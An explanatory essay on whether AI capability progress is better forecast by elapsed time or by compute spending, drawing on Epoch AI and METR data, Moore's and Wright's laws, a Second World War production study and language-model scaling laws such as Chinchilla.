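# Does AI progress follow elapsed time or spending on compute?

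## What does it mean to say that AI progress follows time, or spending?

Forecasters use "AI progress" to mean the improvement over the years in what the best available AI systems can do, such as the share of test questions they answer correctly or the length of the programming jobs they finish. On a suitable scale, this improvement is close to a straight line. Over the same years, the companies that build these systems have multiplied their spending on computing power at a fairly steady rate, so the trend can be interpreted in two ways. On the calendar view, progress arrives at a steady rate per year, and the date is the best guide to what next year's systems will do. On the spending view, progress depends on inputs (money, hardware and research effort), and the date predicts well only because those inputs have grown steadily over time.

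Both views fit past progress, and their forecasts differ only when the growth of spending changes. Suppose the largest developers hold their budgets flat from some year on. A forecaster who extrapolates from elapsed time would expect progress to continue at the same rate, while one who extrapolates from spending would expect it to slow. If budgets jumped tenfold instead, the first forecaster would still expect the same rate, and the second would expect faster progress.

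### Inputs and measures of capability

"Compute" means the computing work that goes into a system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP its developer used to adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the data. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives the two ends of the range. The Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 neural network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, took about 700,000 FLOP to train. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become a product. R&D compute includes both training and experiments, but not the compute used to serve customers.

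Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, through better methods or better data. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a May 2023 essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved roughly every nine months. The estimate has wide uncertainty. It implies that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP this year performs as well as one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP using last year's methods. The larger number is the model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year.

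This kind of estimate measures catch-up progress, the decline in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Forecasters mostly care about frontier progress, the improvement in the best capability available. A technique that reduces the compute needed for old results doesn't necessarily advance the frontier by the same amount.

On the output side, two measures recur in the debate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, estimated the time for the rest, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

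p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a skilled person takes, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model may finish much faster than a person would. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Horizons measured at 80% success are four to six times shorter.

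The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. Any single benchmark soon stops being informative, because the best models all get nearly everything right. The index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. Where the same models have taken two tests, their scores show which test is harder, and a chain of such comparisons links the old model to the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics, which place model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. The units are a convention. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150.

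### Dollars times FLOP per dollar

Training compute grows for two reasons that have little to do with each other:

training compute = dollars spent on training × FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. The performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, larger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth in compute and cheaper computing for about one quarter. If budgets had stayed flat, compute would have grown about 1.5 times a year instead of 5.

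The close match is partly luck, since the figures cover different years. The hardware figure is also the less certain of the two. In its separate analysis of chip prices, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, and the gains were uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. The calculation uses each chip's specified peak speed, which real workloads may not reach. It also uses the price buyers pay, so it counts Nvidia's profit margin as part of the cost of computing.

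Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to three physical factors: more chips per run (1.69 times a year), longer runs (1.53 times) and faster chips (1.41 times). These factors do not correspond neatly to spending and prices. Using more chips costs more money, and so does running the same chips for longer. A faster chip may cost more as well. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016, in constant dollars, but delivers about 200 times the performance.

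### The two views as formulas

The calendar view has the form

capability = f(date)

and Kwa and colleagues supply its purest example. They regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on the date of a model's release, and found a doubling every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. No budget and no FLOP count enters the equation. Epoch AI fits the ECI in the same spirit, with the best score rising in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024.

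The shape of f is disputed. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits METR's data with a sigmoid, a curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. It places recent models on the nearly straight middle stretch. The paper fits only existing data and leaves open whether a plateau will come. A forecaster who prefers the sigmoid still holds a calendar view, because on that curve progress levels off at a certain date regardless of spending.

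The spending view has the form

capability = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the multiplier for efficiency gained through algorithmic progress, so that A × C is effective compute. In 2023 Epoch AI turned this into a forecasting model. It multiplies projected investment by FLOP per dollar to get physical FLOP, multiplies that by algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with an estimate of what transformative AI would take (AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). Investment in the model cannot outrun the economy. The share of world output that could go into a single training run has a ceiling somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46%, an 80% interval, and as spending nears the ceiling its growth falls to that of the economy.

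In the equations, A, the algorithmic term, depends on the calendar year and not on spending. It grows at a rate taken from the record in computer vision and slows as it nears an upper limit. Algorithms would keep improving on schedule even if investment stopped growing. The model therefore ties hardware progress to spending but algorithmic progress to time. A full spending view needs A to depend on spending too.

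### What arrives with the date

When a regression attributes AI progress to time, the date stands in for causes that accumulate as the years pass. Chips get cheaper. Researchers publish ideas, and companies that did nothing to fund them can use them the following year. People write more text and code for models to learn from. Students finish their doctorates, and engineers learn from their last project. Construction crews finish data centres, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build.

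Somebody pays for each of these, so time and spending are harder to separate than the two formulas suggest. The distinction depends on whether a bigger AI budget would speed them up. A single AI company can't control how fast chip prices fall, but the decline is partly a result of the whole industry's orders, which give chipmakers the money and the reason to design the next generation. A data centre needs money to start, but then takes two years to build, more or less regardless of the budget. The calendar view makes most sense as the claim that AI budgets, within the range anyone has tried, barely change the pace of many such things.

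### The argument for spending

The argument that inputs drive progress has four premises:

1. More compute raises capability.
2. Developers buy compute, and most of its growth comes from larger budgets.
3. Money buys much of algorithmic progress too, through salaries and experiments.
4. So if spending stops growing, progress slows.

The best-known statement of the first premise is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* reviews 70 years of AI research and finds that, in several fields, built-in human knowledge helped at first and then hit a plateau, and general methods that could use more computation overtook it. In computer chess, most researchers had tried to program a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed about twenty years later, with search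 and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton gives a handful of good cases that fit, covering much of what the field worked on for decades, but he doesn't count those that might not. His cases don't support the second premise. He attributes progress to the falling cost of a unit of computation, which means that "massively more computation inevitably becomes available" over a little longer than a typical research project, even if nobody's budget grows. Taken by itself, *The Bitter Lesson* is nearly an argument that progress follows elapsed time, because more compute becomes available as time passes.

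Epoch AI's 2023 framework starts from the same history and adds a reason to rank compute above data. The compute for a training run is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its compute, parameters or data) imply that developers should increase parameters and data at about the same rate, so each grows as the square root of compute. If compute rises fivefold in a year, the run needs only about 2.2 times the data, so compute should usually run short first. Epoch AI makes an exception for tasks that depend on scarce, high-quality data, and notes that skills learned elsewhere may transfer poorly to robotics.

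The evidence for the second premise is mostly the arithmetic above on dollars and prices. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall that for decades compute got cheaper and researchers used more of it without making it their main concern. Around 2010, he said, they noticed that bigger models did not bring the diminishing returns they had expected, and developers began to spend on scale deliberately.

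The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. Epoch AI's framework lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insight that anyone can adopt at once, methods that work only at large scale and so go unused until hardware improves, and trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. The evidence for the last two is that in chess engines and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, better algorithms contributed about as much to progress as better hardware did. Insight alone would give no reason for the two contributions to match, but a match is roughly what one would expect if people needed better hardware to find and use the new algorithms.

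Epoch AI calls this conclusion speculative and recommends holding it only tentatively, which seems right. The coincidence also doesn't fully support the third premise. It suggests that algorithms depend on hardware, but hardware improves even at a constant budget, so the pattern could have appeared in those older fields without anyone spending more. Company accounts provide more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding by Denain and Wu, based on the stock-market listings of the developers MiniMax and Z.ai, that final training runs take only a minority of spending on R&D compute. So developers pay for a great deal of compute beyond the runs that produce their models, though this doesn't show how much progress the extra compute yields.

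For compute, the fourth premise follows directly from the other three. Sevilla expects that once further spending no longer seems worthwhile, compute will grow only as fast as its price falls. For algorithms, the premise follows only if new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A flat research budget still pays for a year of research every year. If each year yields the same percentage gain, algorithmic progress continues at the same rate.

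Some rough arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Assume that capability rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and borrow the ImageNet rate of 2.5 times a year for algorithms (an old figure from a narrow field, so only the proportions are of interest). With spending up 3.5 times a year and hardware 1.49 times, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Now hold spending flat:

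| After spending goes flat | Growth of effective compute per year | Pace of progress against before |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve as before | about 3.7 times | about one half |
| Algorithms improve at half their former rate (in logarithms) | about 2.4 times | about one third |
| Algorithms stop improving | about 1.5 times | about 15% |

On the calendar view, the last column would be 100% in every row. Progress never stops in this exercise even on the spending view, because hardware keeps getting cheaper.

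### The case for the calendar

People who extrapolate AI progress by date tend to defend the method by its track record. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr calls AI progress "remarkably regular over time" and describes how people come to agree. They start out suspicious, make their own implicit guesses about the future, and then notice that the straight lines did better. That is a reasonable basis for trusting the method over intuition, but a forecast based on compute could have beaten the same guesses.

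On some measures, AI capability has risen more steadily than its inputs. The performance a dollar buys barely changed until mid-2024, then rose sharply. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to *Trends in AI*. Yet the best ECI score has climbed in a straight line since September 2024. If capability closely followed each input, we would expect its growth to be less even. However, Epoch AI found that progress has been faster since about 2024 on three of the four measures it examined.

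People who think progress follows spending can reasonably reply that the formula uses training compute, not chip sales. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, and estimates that it has more recently grown four- to fivefold a year. This growth rate hardly changed even though the mix of chips, their prices and the length of training runs changed a lot.

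Progress could also follow elapsed time because some steps have to happen in order. A developer cannot learn from a training run before it ends, and runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. The same analysis puts the sensible maximum at about nine months, presumably because a longer run ties the developer to old chips and methods. Doubling the money pays for two runs side by side, but the second starts without the lessons of the first. If enough research works this way, extra spending soon stops speeding up progress.

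Steps that must happen in order limit how much a larger budget can speed up progress, but they don't explain why progress would keep its pace after the budget stops growing. To explain that, proponents of the calendar view have to rely on the cheaper chips, shared ideas and trained people that would keep arriving anyway. Kwa and colleagues, whose trend line is the best evidence for the calendar view, do not claim that these would be enough. They list slower growth in compute among the things that could slow the trend, with better algorithms making up part of the loss.

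## Why can a trend line not tell time and spending apart?

The trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted to release dates would look just as straight if compute had caused all of it, because compute grew at a steady rate over the same years. Economists and engineers faced this problem long before AI, when they tried to forecast the cost of aeroplanes, chips and solar panels. Their two rival rules are Moore's law, in which cost falls with time, and Wright's law, in which it falls with the total amount produced. Both rules fit most technologies on record.

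### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began in 1965 as an observation about the number of components on a computer chip, which doubled every 18 months to two years. Forecasters now use the name for a more general rule, that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

c = B × e^(−mt)

Here c is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is the time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. The formula has no term for anything a company or government does.

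Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture:

c = B × Q^(−w)

Q is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and w sets how strongly cost responds to it. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, a doubling cuts cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. But cumulative production tends to rise along with investment in machinery and research, so many forecasters treat it as a rough measure of total effort.

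Moore's law relates technological progress to elapsed time, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, which is similar to spending. Production and spending aren't the same, since an AI developer buys compute rather than making identical units, but the statistical problem of separating them from time is the same.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate g:

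Q = Q₀ × e^(gt)

Put this into Wright's law:

c = B × (Q₀ × e^(gt))^(−w) = (B × Q₀^(−w)) × e^(−wgt)

The part in brackets doesn't change over time, so cost falls at the constant rate w × g, which is Moore's law with m = w × g.

For example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports 41 years of solar panel data in which the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year, while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.38. Fitting Wright's law directly to the same data also gives an exponent w of 0.38.

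The algebra also works in reverse, so a good fit proves little. If cost falls at rate m for reasons unrelated to production, and production grows at rate g, a regression of cost on production will still return a w of m/g. In the same dataset, milk production improved by about 2% a year (on a measure of performance, since cost data were lacking), while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. Wright's law then requires a w of about 2.6, as if each doubling of cumulative production cut costs by 83%. Hardly anyone would think that dairy farmers learn this much faster than makers of solar panels, and Lafond and colleagues trace such large values partly to their method of estimating production from before the records began.

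A formula associated with the economist William Nordhaus makes the problem explicit by including both influences. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, adopts it on the grounds that both kinds of innovation probably operate:

c = B × Q^(−w) × e^(−mt)

Suppose this formula is true, but a forecaster leaves out the time trend and fits Wright's law alone. When production grows at the constant rate g, the estimate of w will be w + m/g. The extra m/g comes from attributing the whole time trend to production, and the slower production grows, the more the estimate exaggerates its effect.

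Falling costs can also cause production to grow, because cheaper goods sell better. Suppose that cost falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, that demand would have grown by 5% a year at constant prices, and that each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Production then grows by about 15% a year, and a fit of Wright's law gives a w of 10/15, or 0.67, even though production did nothing to lower the cost. AI may have the same problem, since better models bring in customers and investors, who pay for more compute.

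### An AI example with invented numbers

Imagine an index of AI capability that has risen by 15 points a year while training compute has grown fourfold a year. (The numbers are invented, though not far from the real ones.) A fourfold increase is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a model that credits compute with 25 points per tenfold increase also gives 15 points a year. A third model could credit 7.5 points a year to time and 12.5 points to each tenfold increase in compute. All three reproduce the past equally well, and they disagree as soon as compute growth changes:

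| Model | Points a year if compute grows fourfold | If it grows twofold | If it stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 25 points per tenfold of compute | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Half of each | 15 | about 11 | 7.5 |

Any other model also fits if a + 0.6b = 15, where a is the number of points per year and b is the number of points per tenfold increase in compute. More data of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish these models. Ten more years of fourfold annual growth in compute would extend the same straight line, and all of these models would still fit it.

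When two explanatory variables rise together, a regression can estimate their combined effect quite precisely but not the effect of either one. Statisticians call this multicollinearity. Real data contain some noise, so the software will usually still report separate estimates, but with wide margins of error, and adding or removing a few data points may change them a lot.

The figure of 25 points per tenfold increase in compute includes the effects of everything that grew in step with compute, such as research staff, experiments and better data. A forecaster who uses it to predict a slowdown is assuming that all of these would slow down as well.

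### Forecasting contests between the two laws

One way to compare the laws is by how well they would have forecast past progress. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each covering 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they chose a past date, fitted several formulas to the data before it, and checked the forecasts against the later data.

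Wright's law did best, but only marginally. Its errors grew more slowly with the length of the forecast than those of Moore's law, by an amount on the edge of statistical significance. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

They also tried Nordhaus's combined formula, which has the same form as the "half of each" model above. It fitted past data well, but they dropped it from the comparison because its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent. The formula could still be true, since costs may well depend on both time and production. But when the two move together, the estimated split between them is so unreliable that a cruder formula with only one of them forecasts better.

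The laws performed similarly for the reason Sahal gave. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted values of w clustered closely around m/g. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database had too few technologies with non-exponential production growth to tell the laws apart. The narrow advantage of Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that production drives progress.

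Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, mostly from the same database. They gave Wright's law an advantage that no real forecaster has by assuming that future production was known. Wright's law still did only slightly better, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

Their explanation is that adding up production smooths it. A bad year makes a large dent in annual output but a small one in the total of all output so far. If annual production grows at an average rate g with random ups and downs, the variation in the growth of cumulative production is roughly

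variation in cumulative growth = variation in annual growth × √tanh(g/2)

where both variations are standard deviations and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. For an industry growing at 10% a year, the multiplier is about 0.22, so nearly four fifths of the variation disappears. In the record for PVC plastic, the standard deviation was 0.136 for the growth of annual production and 0.024 for the growth of the cumulative total. What remains is close to a smooth exponential, and a regression can't easily distinguish that from the passage of time.

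In AI, unlike in plastics, a sharp change in annual compute would show up quickly even in the cumulative total. With fourfold growth a year, most of the compute ever used dates from the last year or so, and the same formula therefore gives a multiplier of about 0.77. The training compute of a single model isn't a running total, so summing doesn't smooth it. The main obstacle for AI is that training compute has grown so regularly, rather than smoothing.

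Two laws can fit the past equally well and still give very different forecasts. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) fitted both laws to the working lives of craft sent to explore the Moon, planets and other bodies. The typical error was nearly the same, at 2.485 for Moore's law and 2.459 for Wright's law. They also studied satellites. The number of satellites reaching the end of their working lives each year rose rapidly and then levelled off. Once that annual number is flat, the cumulative total grows by the same amount each year, so their version of Wright's law predicts that lifespans will also lengthen by roughly the same amount each year, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep doubling. The satellite data are poor because they leave out the 43% of satellites still in orbit, but the divergence follows from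 the mathematics alone.

Both laws can also fail. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off, at least partly because of pollution controls. Companies kept building plants throughout, and neither law allows for a rise in costs. Debating which law is right can therefore distract from the possibility that the trend will end.

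### A war as an experiment

To separate the effect of production from that of time, researchers need production to change abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost, as it did in the Second World War. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data on American military production from the war, when demand depended largely on the needs of the battlefield. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Price was among the official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the list of March 1942 left it out and put speed of delivery first.

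Production of individual items rose quickly and then flattened or fell, so it didn't follow a smooth exponential. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling throughout. This suggests experience mattered more than the current scale of production, though a steady time trend would also have made labour fall while output was dropping.

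To measure the two influences, the study related monthly changes in cost to monthly changes in cumulative production:

change in log c = −m − w × (change in log Q)

The constant m captures the fall in cost that would occur without any growth in cumulative production, and w captures the response to experience. The study applied this approach to three sets of data:

| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Estimated w | Share of the fall credited to the time trend |
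|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 6.6% | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 0.11 | 54% |

Together, the shares support the study's conclusion that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version published in the *Journal of Economic History*, keeps this conclusion. The time trend's share is smallest in the labour data, which come mostly from the fast-improving aircraft industry. Labour hours are also an incomplete measure of cost, because new machinery can reduce them while raising capital costs.

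The experiment only partly separated time from cumulative production. The correlations between them in the three datasets ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, lower than in most earlier studies but not low. The contract-price result is the most fragile. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margins of error were too wide to rule out the original estimate. The results also depend on estimates of how much each industry had produced before the war. Under any plausible estimate, however, the time trend accounted for less than about 70% of the fall in costs. This rules out a pure version of Moore's law for this period, in which costs fall with time alone, provided that falling costs did not themselves drive demand.

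The half that the study attributes to time is harder to interpret. The time trend in the regression includes the effects of everything except experience with a particular product, and federal research spending grew very fast during the war. The study had no research data for individual products, so some of the progress it attributes to time could have come from government spending elsewhere. The researchers tested for one kind of spillover by adding total war production to the regression, and found no consistent effect.

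Their term "experience" is similarly broad. They cite earlier research on Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers. That research found that new equipment accounted for most of the gains that people had credited to learning. This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to know how workers learn, but it matters less for the spending view, because equipment costs money too.

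The fifty-fifty split is a poor guide to AI, because the factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, and the study measured how cheaply they could make another unit of the same design. The nearest equivalent in AI is catch-up progress, not progress at the frontier. Still, the study shows that a surge in orders can speed up progress, and that even then a good part of the progress may have other causes. It also found that the effect of experience varied widely between products, which is a reason to measure it directly for AI.

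### Improvement without faster patenting

Among older technologies, the best evidence for the calendar view comes from patents. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) compared how well time and measures of effort explain technical improvement. In some fields, the number of patents did not grow exponentially, but performance still improved at a constant percentage rate.

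If patents measure effort, Wright's law has trouble explaining this. Suppose inventors in some field file the same number of patents every year. The cumulative total doubles after ten years, doubles again after another twenty, and then needs forty more. Since Wright's law links each doubling to a fixed percentage gain, progress should slow down steadily, and in these fields it did not. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, conclude that the exponential trend is fundamental in the long run and independent of effort. (Magee worked on both papers.)

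This conclusion seems too strong. Patents are a reasonable proxy for research effort, and Singh and colleagues cite a review that found a significant correlation between patenting and research spending. But a field also improves through effort that never appears in its own patents. Camera makers, for example, benefit from chip research that chipmakers pay for. Singh and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that their time trend captures advances in science, spillovers from other technologies and growth in production. The patent evidence therefore suggests that progress in a field doesn't depend closely on that field's own effort, but it can't show that progress would continue if effort stopped growing everywhere.

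The researchers also estimated improvement rates for 1,757 fields that cover nearly the whole US patent system. The rates ranged from 1.9% a year for a group of skin treatments to 228.8% a year for a kind of network software. They had little to do with how many patents a field contained, which counts against the idea that more effort in a field means faster progress there. However, the researchers inferred these rates from patterns of citation between patents, and only about 30 fields have good direct measurements. The range also counts against the view that progress follows elapsed time. If one field improves a hundred times faster than another over the same years, something other than the date determines the rate, and a forecaster would need to know what it is before assuming that the rate will last.

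Other research on older technologies is mixed. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues mention work showing that technologies can improve considerably before anyone produces them in quantity. This is evidence against production as the cause, but not against spending, because laboratories also cost money. Nagy and colleagues mention evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. A constant yearly rate would then be only a short-run approximation, and Nagy and colleagues suggest that Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's law over longer horizons.

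### What could separate the two views for AI

Researchers who want to separate time from spending in AI need cases where the two did not rise together. Comparing models released at about the same date but trained with different amounts of compute is one option. Another is to compare models trained with the same compute at different dates. They can also look for breaks in the growth of compute. The three models from the invented example make different predictions in each case:

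| Comparison | 15 points a year | 25 points per tenfold of compute | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models from the same month, one with ten times the compute | 0 points apart | 25 points apart | 12.5 points apart |
| Two models with equal compute, released two years apart | 30 points apart | 0 points apart | 15 points apart |
| A year in which frontier compute only doubles | gain of 15 points | gain of 7.5 points | gain of about 11 points |

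Compute varies more within a single year in AI than in most technologies, because developers release small and large models in the same year. Industry-wide records for solar panels, by contrast, contain one price and one production total per year. With hundreds of AI models, a regression that includes both compute and release date has a reasonable chance of separating their effects.

Both comparisons between models have limitations. Models released in the same month may come from developers with very different skills and data. If the better-funded developers also have the better researchers, a simple comparison will overstate the effect of compute. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models of different sizes from one developer, preferably trained by the same method.

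Comparing models at equal training compute isolates the effect of better methods and data, but it doesn't show what produced them. If a model released two years later scores 30 points higher with the same training compute, the gain could be attributed to the passage of time, but the developer may have spent far more on experiments in those two years. Holding training compute fixed doesn't control for most of what companies spend on research.

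Breaks in the growth of inputs come closest to the wartime experiment, because they can affect training runs and research budgets together. But something other than AI progress must cause the break. If investors cut their budgets because new models disappointed them, then slow progress caused the drop in compute, and the correlation would wrongly seem to support the spending view. A ban on chip exports or a fire at a chip factory would be a better test.

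The break also has to last, because models already in training would continue to appear for months after a cut in spending, and developers would still be applying the results of earlier experiments. For a while, capability would seem to follow elapsed time even if it depended entirely on spending.

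## What does extra compute buy when the methods are held fixed?

Researchers can separate the effects of compute and time in controlled experiments, which they can't do with industry records. They can train a series of models within a few months, keeping the design, training method and source of text the same and changing only the scale. Any difference between the models then comes from scale, since the date and the state of the art have hardly changed. These experiments are the most direct test of the spending view's first premise, that more compute raises capability.

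### The form of the law

Most of the experiments measure loss instead of test scores. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

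As training compute C rises, loss L falls along a curve of this form:

L = E + k × C^(−a)

Researchers estimate k and a from their trained models. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove, because even a perfect reader of English can't always guess the next word. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss.

Apart from E, this is Wright's law with loss in place of cost and compute in place of cumulative production. But the exponent can't include the effect of passing years, which w did for milk production, because the researcher chooses C for each model.

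### How Chinchilla corrected the first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050, over about eight orders of magnitude. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss only slightly. The researchers left out a term for irreducible loss because they saw no sign of the curve flattening, though they noted that it must flatten eventually.

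"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how to divide a compute budget, C, between a bigger model and more text. It concluded that the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers later built models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trained most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

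Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of several sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Their fitted formula splits the reducible loss into a part due to limited size and a part due to limited data:

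L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula shows what was wrong with Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, DeepMind. Most of its reducible loss came from a shortage of data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text, with about the same compute:

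| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This was a proper test of a prediction, although the two models were the only comparable runs at that scale.

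Hoffmann and colleagues say Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer because of their learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each step of training adjusts the model. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for every run, so results taken partway through a run looked worse than results from a run planned to stop at that point. Most of their models were also very small. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, make up a large share of a small model's parameters.

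*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduces the original result and removes the differences one at a time. Counting the compute in the last layer brings the exponent for model size to 0.70, correcting the warm-up period at the start of training brings it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser brings it to 0.52. The paper reaches 0.52 without decaying the learning rate, which suggests that the learning-rate schedule mattered less than Hoffmann and colleagues thought.

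*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have since found roughly equal scaling too, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the quality of the data. Kaplan and colleagues held their methods fixed, and the law they found partly reflected those methods. Other experiments of this kind may have the same limitation.

### Why steady gains need exponential growth

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer, taking the irreducible loss as 1.9. At that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, a cut of about 19%. Halving it takes far more:

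2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700 times the compute

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,700-fold increase takes 5.3 years.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent. The table compares the 0.050 of Kaplan and colleagues, the 0.093 of Gundlach and colleagues, and the 0.154 implied by the formula behind Chinchilla:

| Exponent | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss | Years at 4.1-fold growth |
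|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times | 9.8 |
| 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700 times | 5.3 |
| 0.154 | 30% | about 90 times | 3.2 |

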